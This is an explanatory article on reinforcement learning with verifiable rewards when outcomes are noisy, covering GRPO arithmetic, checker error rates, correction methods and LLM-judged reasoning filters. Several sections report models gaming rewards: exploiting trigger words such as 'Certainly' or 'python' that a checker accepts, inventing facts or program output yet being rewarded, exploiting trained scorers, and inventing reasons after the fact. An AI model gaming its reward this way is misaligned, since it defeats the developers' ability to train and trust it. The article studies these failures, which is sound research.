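# Reasoning-quality filters for reinforcement learning on noisy outcomes

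## Outcome rewards and what it means for ground truth to be missing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using a program to check the result of each response and give a reward when the result passes. It works well in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a suite of tests can show whether a response is right. Developers would also like to use it in finance, medicine and law. Decisions in those fields have results that a program can read, such as a stock's return, a patient's recovery or a court's ruling, but a good result is weak evidence of a good decision. Reasoning-quality filters are one proposed remedy. They score the reasoning that the model wrote before deciding, and the score determines how much the result counts in training.

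### From a prompt to an update

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for refining a language model after its initial training. Until then, the usual approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response. *Tulu 3* replaced that second model with a simple verification function.

One round of training starts with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to it. Each response is a rollout and contains some reasoning followed by a final answer. A checker compares the final answer with a reference, or runs the program in the response against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An update then changes the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more probable and the others less probable. DeepSeek trained a model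 this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 32 questions per round and 16 rollouts per question. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The size of each push comes from an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a separate network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a given prompt. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

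$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation.

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Dividing the squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G would give advantages of about ±0.87.) Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so the update reinforces or discourages good steps and mistakes in the same response equally.

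If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If only one rollout succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the rollouts mostly score alike, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias of the method. It also gives a lone lucky success a larger advantage than a lucky success in a more evenly split group. The formula does not account for why a rollout was rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

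### Three ways for ground truth to be missing

A ground-truth label is a trusted record of whether a response or decision was right. People say many tasks outside mathematics lack ground truth, but they use the phrase for three situations that need different remedies.

Some tasks, such as writing a letter to a bereaved client, have no reference answer and never will. The checker has nothing to compare the response with, so developers use a substitute, such as another model's assessment or the most common answer among the policy's own rollouts.

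In other tasks the outcome is measured exactly but depends partly on luck. The checker can read a stock's return over the next ten days without error, but the price may have moved for reasons no analyst could have foreseen.

A model can still learn from outcomes affected by this kind of luck. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model stated a probability p, and its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many questions, stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. The model's mean squared error on 1,265 later questions fell from 0.215 to 0.199. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.25, and the market's prices gave 0.151. That run used ReMax, an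 algorithm related to GRPO. Under standard GRPO without safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers dropped the division by the standard deviation, the share fell to 7.9%.

Luck averages out across questions but not across rollouts, because all the rollouts for one prompt are scored against the same outcome. Sampling sixteen forecasts of an election instead of four therefore doesn't reduce the effect of luck. Outcomes like these also arrive late. *Future-as-Label* (2026) extends RLVR to events that resolve only after the model has answered, and the training environment in *FutureWorld* (2026) stores each prediction and adds the reward once the event has happened.

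In the remaining situation, the trainer has a record of something other than what they want to know. A diagnosis code is what someone entered in a patient's file, perhaps with billing in mind, and the patient may have had a different disease. A verdict may be wrong, or may rest on a procedural point. A model trained on such records learns to predict what coders enter or what courts decide. More data does not fix this, because the errors can all be in the same direction.

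Error rates in answer keys written by people give some idea of how common bad records are. Gupta and Joshi cite annotation errors in 62% of a sample from Text2SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query, and wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. An expert can recheck a database query, but nobody can rerun a trial to see whether the verdict was right.

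A checker can also introduce a proxy when a true answer exists. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes a task in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the labels are correct, and models trained against it often list each example's label instead of inferring the rule.

Real cases can combine these difficulties. Whether a patient is readmitted to hospital within a month depends partly on chance, and one hospital's records show only readmissions to that hospital.

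### Two analysts and one rising stock

Suppose a model is given a company's filings and some recent news, and must decide whether to buy the stock. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the stock's movement over the next ten days supports the decision, and 0 otherwise. Of four rollouts, two decide to buy and two decline. One decision to buy is based on filings that show the company has repaid its debt and its orders have grown. The other is based on a takeover offer that the model made up. The stock rises, so both decisions to buy receive a reward of 1.

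The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, as in the worked example, and both buyers get an advantage of +1. The update therefore reinforces inventing takeovers as strongly as reading the filings.

A reasoning filter is any rule that uses a score of the written reasoning to keep, drop or reweight an outcome signal, which is whatever the world or a checker returns after the decision. If a filter sets the reward to zero when a response relies on a fact missing from the documents, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0. The rollout that read the filings and bought now has an advantage of +1.73, and the one that invented the takeover and bought has −0.58. The advantages of the two rollouts that declined also change, from −1 to −0.58, even though their rewards are still 0, because GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage relative to its group.

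*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a reasoning-quality filter on market returns, which are noisy outcomes, and *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one called PROF on mathematics problems, where outcomes can be checked.

### Errors measured against a sound decision

Researchers working on RLVR usually define a checker's errors by whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a false positive as an incorrect answer that the checker accepts, and a false negative as a correct answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi observe that this is already a choice about what the reward should track. If it should track valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

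For noisy outcomes the second choice is the useful one. A decision is sound if the facts it relies on are real and the choice follows from them, given what was available at the time. A false positive is then a reward for an unsound response, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a sound one. The four rollouts above sort differently under the two definitions (the reasons for declining are new here):

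| Rollout | Reward | Against the outcome | Against soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, citing the filings | 1 | Correct | Rightly rewarded |
| Buys, citing an invented takeover | 1 | Correct | False positive |
| Declines, citing a serious pending lawsuit | 0 | Incorrect | False negative |
| Declines, citing an invented fraud inquiry | 0 | Incorrect | Rightly unrewarded |

A stock return records the outcome without error, so a filter has nothing to repair there, but it is a very inaccurate measure of whether the decision was sound. Suppose sound decisions beat the market 55% of the time and unsound ones 50% (invented but plausible figures). As a measure of soundness, the reward then has a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 45%. Only the gap of five percentage points between sound and unsound decisions, which is the quantity J in the next section, provides any information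 about the reasoning.

Ye and colleagues give a formula for the mathematical case. Let α be the share of responses with valid reasoning and ε the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is α + ε(1 − α). A policy can raise this reward by reasoning validly more often, or by finding invalid routes that reach the right answer, which increases ε without increasing α.

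The case for a filter therefore depends largely on the size of ε. When the answer to a problem is a particular long number, bad reasoning seldom produces it. On a medical question with four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes training a medical model with GRPO, lists correct answers reached through illogical or factually wrong reasoning among its significant limitations. When the task is to predict whether a stock will beat the market, ε is near one half, and the assumption that valid reasoning always succeeds also fails.

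Even in mathematics, a response can reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. This is a share of the correct responses only, so it does not estimate ε. In one of their training examples, the task is to find a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams in as few weighings as possible. The response begins by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The two sides would be unequal even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unsupported. The response still receives the full reward because its final answer, two weighings, is correct.

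This may not matter when an answer key exists and the user wants only the answer. DeepSeek's researchers left the reasoning unconstrained, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, and the rise in AIME accuracy suggests that outcome rewards alone can greatly improve performance in mathematics. Defining errors by soundness also makes them harder to count. Anyone with an answer key can count wrong answers that passed, but counting unsound decisions takes an expert or another model, whose own mistakes enter the count. The 26.28% figure therefore depends on how accurately Claude judged the proofs.

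### Where the score comes from

A filter needs knowledge that the outcomes do not contain. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for RLVR, assuming a checker that never rejects a correct response. Suppose a monitor sees everything that training produces, including the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients. In one world every accepted response is correct, and in another some accepted responses are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution, and the monitor will raise false alarms in the first world as often as true alarms in the second. The records include the written reasoning, so a filter that reads the reasoning still needs some independent knowledge of what is correct. Moya and colleagues get this knowledge from audits, which reveal the true label of some accepted responses.

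Most reasoning filters use something that takes less effort than an audit. The simplest are rules, such as searching the source document for each quoted figure. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output, often with written comments. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of reasoning, given the prompt and the earlier steps. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that PRMs arose because models can reach correct answers through incorrect procedures. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge uses to grade a response. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies rubrics to solutions that jump to the right answer with no valid derivation.

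Policies can learn to exploit trained scorers. DeepSeek's researchers saw this happen during large-scale training, so they decided against using neural reward models to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks.

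## How errors in the reward change what a model learns

In the invented stock example, 55% of sound decisions and 50% of unsound ones earned a reward. In an idealised model of GRPO, a policy trained for long enough on even this small difference would learn to decide soundly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this with a short piece of algebra.

### The gap between sound and unsound responses

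Let T be the share of sound responses that earn a reward and F the share of unsound responses that earn one. Youden's index is

$$J = T - F$$

The false negative rate is 1 − T and the false positive rate is F, so J is also 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that rewards sound and unsound responses equally often, and negative for one that rewards unsound responses more often. Rad and colleagues sort responses into correct and incorrect, but the algebra works for any two classes.

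They treat each prompt as a multi-armed bandit, which is a choice among options that pay out at different rates. In the simplest version the policy has two options, a sound response and an unsound one. If a share u of its responses is unsound, the average reward is

$$m = (1-u)T + uF = T - uJ$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is s = √(m(1 − m)). GRPO subtracts m from each reward and divides by s. A sound response earns T on average, which gives it an expected advantage of (T − m)/s, or uJ/s. An unsound response earns F on average, which gives it (F − m)/s, or −(1 − u)J/s. The difference between them is

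$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] - E[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{J}{s}$$

(Here m and s describe all the responses the policy might give. A real group of eight or sixteen rollouts only estimates them.)

Suppose half the responses are unsound. With a perfect checker, s is 0.5 and the gap is 2. With the stock signal, s is still almost 0.5, but J is 0.05, so the gap is only 0.1.

Over many small updates, the share of unsound responses changes at the rate

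$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{s} \, u^2(1-u)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of u(1 − u) is there because GRPO needs both kinds of response in order to compare them, and the other because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to shift. Apart from J, everything in the fraction and the factors after it is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, u falls towards 0 and the policy becomes sound. At zero, nothing pushes the policy either way. Below zero, u rises towards 1 and training makes the policy worse.

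The size of J affects only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to make the same progress. By the same reasoning, the stock signal would need about twenty times as many. More steps do not help if the policy never produces a sound response, because there is then none to reinforce.

### A test on programming problems

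To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem. Unit tests supplied the true result, which the researchers flipped at random at set rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
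|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Runs with a higher J did better, and the boundary between learning and unlearning fell at a J of about zero. It is less certain that noise changes only the speed of learning. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would have. The collapse at a J of −0.1 was surprisingly fast. The researchers suggest that failing models may have written longer responses, some of which exceeded the length limit and automatically received zero, which would have lowered J further.

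In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas imply that errors should eventually shrink faster without false negatives, which is the setting that did worse. The gap J/s is a better explanation. When most responses are wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives gives out few rewards, so s is small and the gap is large. If every problem had the average starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap would be about 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. Groups of eight make the difference smaller but do not reverse it.

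### What the analysis leaves out

Real training usually has a fixed budget, so a model that learns twenty times more slowly may run out of steps. Many developers also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the share of unsound responses settles between zero and its level in the reference model, at a point that depends on J. Noise then affects the final result as well as the speed of learning. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), which used a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

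That experiment also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token. Adding it back in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. Clipping makes almost no difference in the bandit analysis, but only because the analysis assumes very small updates.

The analysis also treats the error on each rollout as independent, but all the rollouts for one stock share the same luck. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studies shared errors like this. If an error reverses every reward in a group, so that 1, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times its error-free value, so it has the correct sign as long as q is below one half.

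The experiments trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on average over two late evaluations. Reversing the rewards for whole groups of rollouts up to 20% of the time lowered the score by less than one point, and doing so 30% of the time lowered it by 2.0 points. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only a few runs. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the rewards for 10% of rollouts individually gave a final score of 0.863, compared with 0.884 without noise, so errors shared across a group appear to do less damage than independent ones.

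Plesner and colleagues drew fresh noise each time a problem came up again, but the noise in historical data is fixed. If a developer trains a model for several passes over the same three years of stock prices, each lucky return is the same on every pass, and the model can memorise it.

The analysis's most serious omission is that the chance of an error can depend on the response itself. When it does, the equations still hold at any given moment, but J changes with the policy, and the analysis does not predict how.

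### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. It is systematic if its probability also depends on another property of the prompt or response, such as format, length or a particular word. This distinction comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Gupta and Joshi add that a systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

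When a stock falls because of an unforeseeable strike, the reward for a sound decision to buy it contains a random error. The error is systematic in a year when nearly every stock rises, because nearly every decision to buy is rewarded. A policy can exploit this by buying regardless of what the filings contain.

Models can withstand a lot of random error in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though the bandit analysis predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4.

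Part of Qwen's resilience may be unrelated to the rewards. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in one experiment, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model, the tolerance figures may not carry over to other models.

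Egashira and colleagues show what happens when the errors have a pattern. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program always knows the right answer, and built particular faults into the checker:

- When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and then learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. The fault only delayed them.
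- When it accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. With no differences left to learn from, accuracy stuck at a plateau.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also reached a plateau, at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's figures, against 85.6% with a clean checker.
- When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The two words had such different effects because they came with different ways of answering. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, but when the models used "python", they wrote something like a program and made up its output instead of doing the working that had given them correct answers.

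The initial error rate did not predict any of this, and the collapse could begin with very few false positives. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start, multiplied by the extra advantage the trigger brought. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little advantage, and the models did not exploit it. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the checker on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

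### "Good enough" and "destructive"

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) appears to contradict the more optimistic results. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answer keys made from its own mistakes. Earlier researchers had used the same data and found that training on entirely wrong answers worked surprisingly well. Zhu and Kang rechecked the answers and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong ones were right. After they removed these, the model trained only on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with clean training, no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its answer in the required box.

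The model also received 149% more reward on wrong answers than on right ones because it already tended to give the wrong ones, and training made it more confident in them.

Human errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang corrected their Text2SQL sample, in which 62% of the examples had annotation errors. Five larger models were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

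Both titles can be right because the errors differ, and calculating J separately for each question shows how. When Plesner and colleagues reverse groups at random 30% of the time, J averages 0.4 on every question, so the right answer always has the higher expected reward. On a question with a wrong answer key, the right answer never earns a reward, so T is zero, and J is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the keyed wrong answer. The average J over the whole dataset can be well above zero even when J is negative on such questions.

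The reversed questions in Lv's experiment also had a negative J, yet Qwen learned, possibly because a reversed reward rewards every wrong answer equally and wrong answers to different questions have little in common. Zhu and Kang's keys instead reward particular mistakes the model makes habitually.

The papers' results also differ less than their titles suggest. Reversing the reward on 40% of the questions lowered the accuracy of Lv's model by 3.8 points. When half the questions had wrong answer keys, the five improved training algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on clean data. Whether losses of this size are acceptable depends on how much accuracy the training was supposed to add.

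For outcomes outside mathematics, this suggests asking where the errors come from before counting them. Luck in a stock price resembles Plesner's reversed groups, while a diagnosis code that follows billing habits resembles a wrong answer key. The problem is worse if the model learned the same habits from medical records before reinforcement learning began.

### Correcting for known error rates

The main alternative to filtering leaves the individual rewards alone and adjusts the arithmetic for the errors they contain on average. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. Their backward correction replaces each reward r with

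$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 then becomes about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. The average reward is exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, as it would be with a perfect checker.

The correction increases the variance of the rewards. In the stock example, F is 0.5 and J is 0.05, so the corrected rewards are +10 and −10. A sound decision still earns 1 on average, but only because it gets +10 slightly more often than −10.

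The forward correction avoids dividing by J and needs only the false negative rate, n. It weights each accepted response by n and each rejected response by n − 1. These weights average zero for correct responses and −J for incorrect ones, so the update pushes the policy away from wrong answers without penalising right ones on average. Both corrections must be applied after the point where GRPO would normalise the rewards. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel the backward correction completely.

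To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the forward correction beat ordinary rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four models. It also helped when the errors depended on the format of the answer. Average accuracy rose from 20.3% in the untrained model to 31.9% with the correction, but fell to 17.6% without it.

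Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys and saw no consistent improvement, even though they gave it the true noise rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against exploitable errors.

A correction is also a poor substitute for a filter when the problem is luck. It treats every reward of 1 alike, whether the buyer read the filings or invented a takeover. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, and changing the learning rate adds no information about the reasoning. The method also requires outside knowledge, because someone must recognise sound decisions to estimate how often they go unrewarded.

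### Letting the luck average out

If luck is as likely to help as to hurt, its effects will cancel out over enough outcomes, and a filter may be unnecessary. But if sound decisions succeed 55% of the time and unsound ones 50%, telling them apart with ordinary statistical confidence takes about 800 of each, all about different events.

Forecasting provides enough events to try this. Turtel and colleagues trained their Polymarket model with guardrails for stability, and simulated bets on its forecasts returned over 10%. *FutureWorld* reports that Jeen and colleagues improved a 120-billion-parameter model's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, by training it on about 10,000 resolved questions.

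In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) go further and train the model to gather its own evidence. The model searches the web and reads pages published before a cutoff date, then makes a forecast and receives a reward based on its squared error. It trained on just over 2,100 questions and saw each only once, so no lucky result was rewarded twice. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of squared error, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.256. This small difference is best treated as a tie, but the trained model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

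Some developers score the reasoning. *FutureWorld* mentions a system by UniPat AI that grades forecasts in progress against rubrics, and criticises it for rewarding something other than the forecast's accuracy. The outcome-based results support that criticism as far as accuracy is concerned, because they show that models can learn from noisy outcomes without a score for their reasoning, given a suitable scoring rule and thousands of different events.

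Outcomes don't show that the reasoning became sound. They distinguish the two buyers in the stock example only if the one who invents takeovers also picks worse stocks elsewhere. A policy that chooses well and makes up its reasons afterwards earns as much as one that gives its real reasons, so J is zero between them and more outcomes won't distinguish them.

A filter can supply information that the outcomes lack, but it also makes errors, and these usually depend on how the response is written. Adding a filter to a reward based on stock returns can therefore replace luck, which the policy cannot control, with errors that it can learn to trigger.

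## When a reasoning filter adds information to a noisy outcome

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often sound and unsound decisions succeed and how often each kind passes the filter. The simplest way to combine the two signals is to give a reward of 1 only if the decision succeeds and its reasoning passes the filter. The arithmetic in this section is the author's own and uses invented rates, but it builds on the bandit analysis by Rad and colleagues.

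### Requiring both a success and a pass

Suppose sound decisions succeed at rate a and unsound ones at rate b, while the filter passes sound decisions at rate c and unsound ones at rate d. Suppose also that the two errors are independent given soundness. In other words, among sound decisions the lucky ones are no more likely to pass than the unlucky ones, and the same goes for unsound decisions. A sound decision then earns the reward with probability ac and an unsound one with probability bd, so

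$$J = ac - bd$$

Take a case where half the decisions are sound, a is 0.55, b is 0.45, c is 0.80 and d is 0.40. (The outcome is slightly more informative here than in the earlier stock example, where unsound decisions succeeded half the time.)

| Reward given for | Sound decisions rewarded | Unsound decisions rewarded | J | Share of rewarded decisions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 55% |
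| Passing the filter | 80% | 40% | 0.40 | 67% |
| Both | 44% | 18% | 0.26 | 71% |

Adding the filter to the outcome raises J from 0.10 to 0.26. The filter takes the reward away from 27% of the unsound decisions (these had succeeded by luck) but from only 11% of the sound ones.

Rearranging the formula shows where the 0.26 comes from:

$$ac - bd = \frac{c+d}{2}(a-b) + \frac{a+b}{2}(c-d)$$

The first term is the outcome's J multiplied by the filter's average pass rate, or 0.06. The second is the filter's J multiplied by the average success rate, or 0.20. The judge therefore supplies about three quarters of the signal. If success were pure luck, with a and b both at 0.50, the combined J would still be 0.20, all from the judge. A model trained this way learns mostly the judge's opinion, though a developer may describe it as trained on market returns.

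A filter with a J of 0.40 is plausible but not guaranteed. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge whether two smaller models had answered exam-style questions correctly. The judges' J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the subject, the judge and the model that wrote the answers. These figures measure how well the judges detected correct answers, which may be easier or harder than detecting sound decisions. If a filter passed 60% of responses on average, a J of 0.09 would give a combined J of about 0.11, hardly better than the outcome alone, and a J of 0.67 would give about 0.40.

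### Why precision and J rank the options differently

The last column of the table is the reward's precision, the share of rewarded decisions that are sound. Using both signals gives the highest precision, but the filter alone gives the highest J.

Adding a check improves precision if sound decisions pass it more often than unsound ones. Success multiplies the odds that a decision is sound by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and passing the filter multiplies them by 2. Together they raise even odds to 2.44 to 1, a probability of 71%. But each check also rejects some sound decisions. Requiring success as well as a pass withholds the reward from 45% of the sound decisions that passed the filter, a loss that is reflected in J but not in precision.

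Which measure matters depends on how the developer trains the model. One method is to train the model to imitate the rewarded responses and discard the rest, so only the mixture of sound and unsound responses among those kept matters. A model that reproduced this mixture exactly would go from 50% sound responses to 71% after one round with both signals, or to 67% with the filter alone. Using both signals requires sampling more responses, because only 31% earn both, while 60% pass the filter.

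GRPO also learns from the responses that earn nothing, so it pushes the policy away from a sound decision that passes the filter but loses money. The two methods divide J by different things. If p is the share of sound responses and m is the average reward, then

$$\text{gain in sound share from imitation} = \frac{p(1-p)J}{m}, \qquad \text{GRPO advantage gap} = \frac{J}{s}$$

Requiring both signals roughly halves m, from 0.60 to 0.31, which more than makes up for the lower J when the model imitates. It lowers s only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46. The GRPO gap is therefore 0.82 for the filter alone, 0.56 for both signals and 0.20 for the outcome alone.

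Plesner and colleagues advise developers to prioritise precision, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J. Gupta and Joshi list this as an open disagreement. The training method probably explains only part of the disagreement. When sound responses are rare, s also shrinks as false positives become rarer, so GRPO favours the more precise of two rewards with the same J.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Training on a model's own answers, with votes weighted by the checker, beat training on unweighted majority votes for all 15 pairs of models and benchmarks. Using the same checker to discard answers did harm.

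### Filters that add nothing or do harm

If the outcome's rates stay the same but the filter passes 60% of both sound and unsound decisions, the combined J is 0.06, lower than the outcome's 0.10, and precision stays at 55%. The filter is discarding successes at random, so a developer who trains by imitation needs more samples but is otherwise unaffected. With GRPO, the filter slows learning.

A filter can also reject reasoning that is sound but unusual. Suppose the judge expects a conventional analyst's report, and so passes only 40% of sound decisions but 60% of unsound ones, which tend to follow that format. J is then −0.05, and GRPO would make the policy worse, even though training on the outcome alone would have improved it. GRPO already narrows the policy's range of approaches. Rad and colleagues show that in their idealised model, even with a perfect reward, the policy converges on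 whichever correct approach was most common at the start. A judge that prefers conventional reasoning would narrow the range further.

In a third case, the model has learned to write unsound responses that always pass the filter, while 80% of sound ones still pass. The combined J is −0.01. The filter becomes harmful well before this point. Once about 76% of unsound responses pass, the combined J falls below 0.10, the J of the outcome alone. At that rate the filter still passes sound responses slightly more often than unsound ones, so its own J is positive, but the developer would do better without it.

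Real margins may be narrower than these figures suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62. Independent random errors shouldn't do so much damage at that J, so those judges' errors probably followed patterns that the policy could reproduce.

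### What has to be true of the reasoning

The filter helps only if reasoning quality predicts decision quality, which it may not. *VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, includes cases where correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer. In a stock market, prices may already reflect everything in a company's filings. If so, careful reading would earn no more than guessing, a would equal b, and the filter would teach careful reading without improving returns. The trading experiments can test whether better reasoning goes with better returns.

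The judge also has to recognise good reasoning when it cannot know the right answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) casts doubt on whether it can. Judging the steps takes much of the same knowledge as judging the answer, so a model that fails at one may fail at the other. In the paper's tests, fluent reasoning led weak judges to overrate wrong answers, and stronger judges were still vulnerable to well-written but misleading chains. This is less of a problem for some parts of soundness. For example, a judge can check whether a quoted debt figure appears in the filings without predicting the stock's price.

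Another condition is that the written reasoning reflects what produced the decision. If the policy makes up its reasons afterwards, c and d move closer together.

Finally, sound responses have to occur often enough for training to reinforce them. If only 1% of responses were sound, a group of eight rollouts would contain a sound one about 8% of the time. Even with both signals, only 2.4% of the rewarded responses would be sound, so a model trained to imitate them would mostly copy unsound ones. GRPO would still increase the share of sound responses, but roughly 500 times more slowly than if half the responses were sound.

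### Keeping luck out of the score

The formula also assumes that the filter's errors are independent of luck. Only successful decisions can earn the reward, so the judge's pass rates on failures don't affect J. Suppose the judge is shown whether the stock rose, and passes 90% of the sound successes and 70% of the unsound ones. If it rejects enough failures, its overall pass rates can still be 80% for sound decisions and 40% for unsound ones, and an audit of those rates would not reveal the problem. But J falls from 0.26 to 0.55 × 0.90 − 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.18. If the judge passed every success, J would drop back to 0.10 and the filter would add nothing.

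Knowing how a case turned out can change how human experts judge the reasoning behind it. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam to score the trainees in six written cases. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient recovered in one and got worse in the other. Trainees scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25, below the pass mark of 6, when the patient got worse.

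The supervisors' comments would not have revealed the bias, because about 97% of their points were about the diagnostic process rather than the result. Their scores did not change significantly when they rescored the cases after writing their comments.

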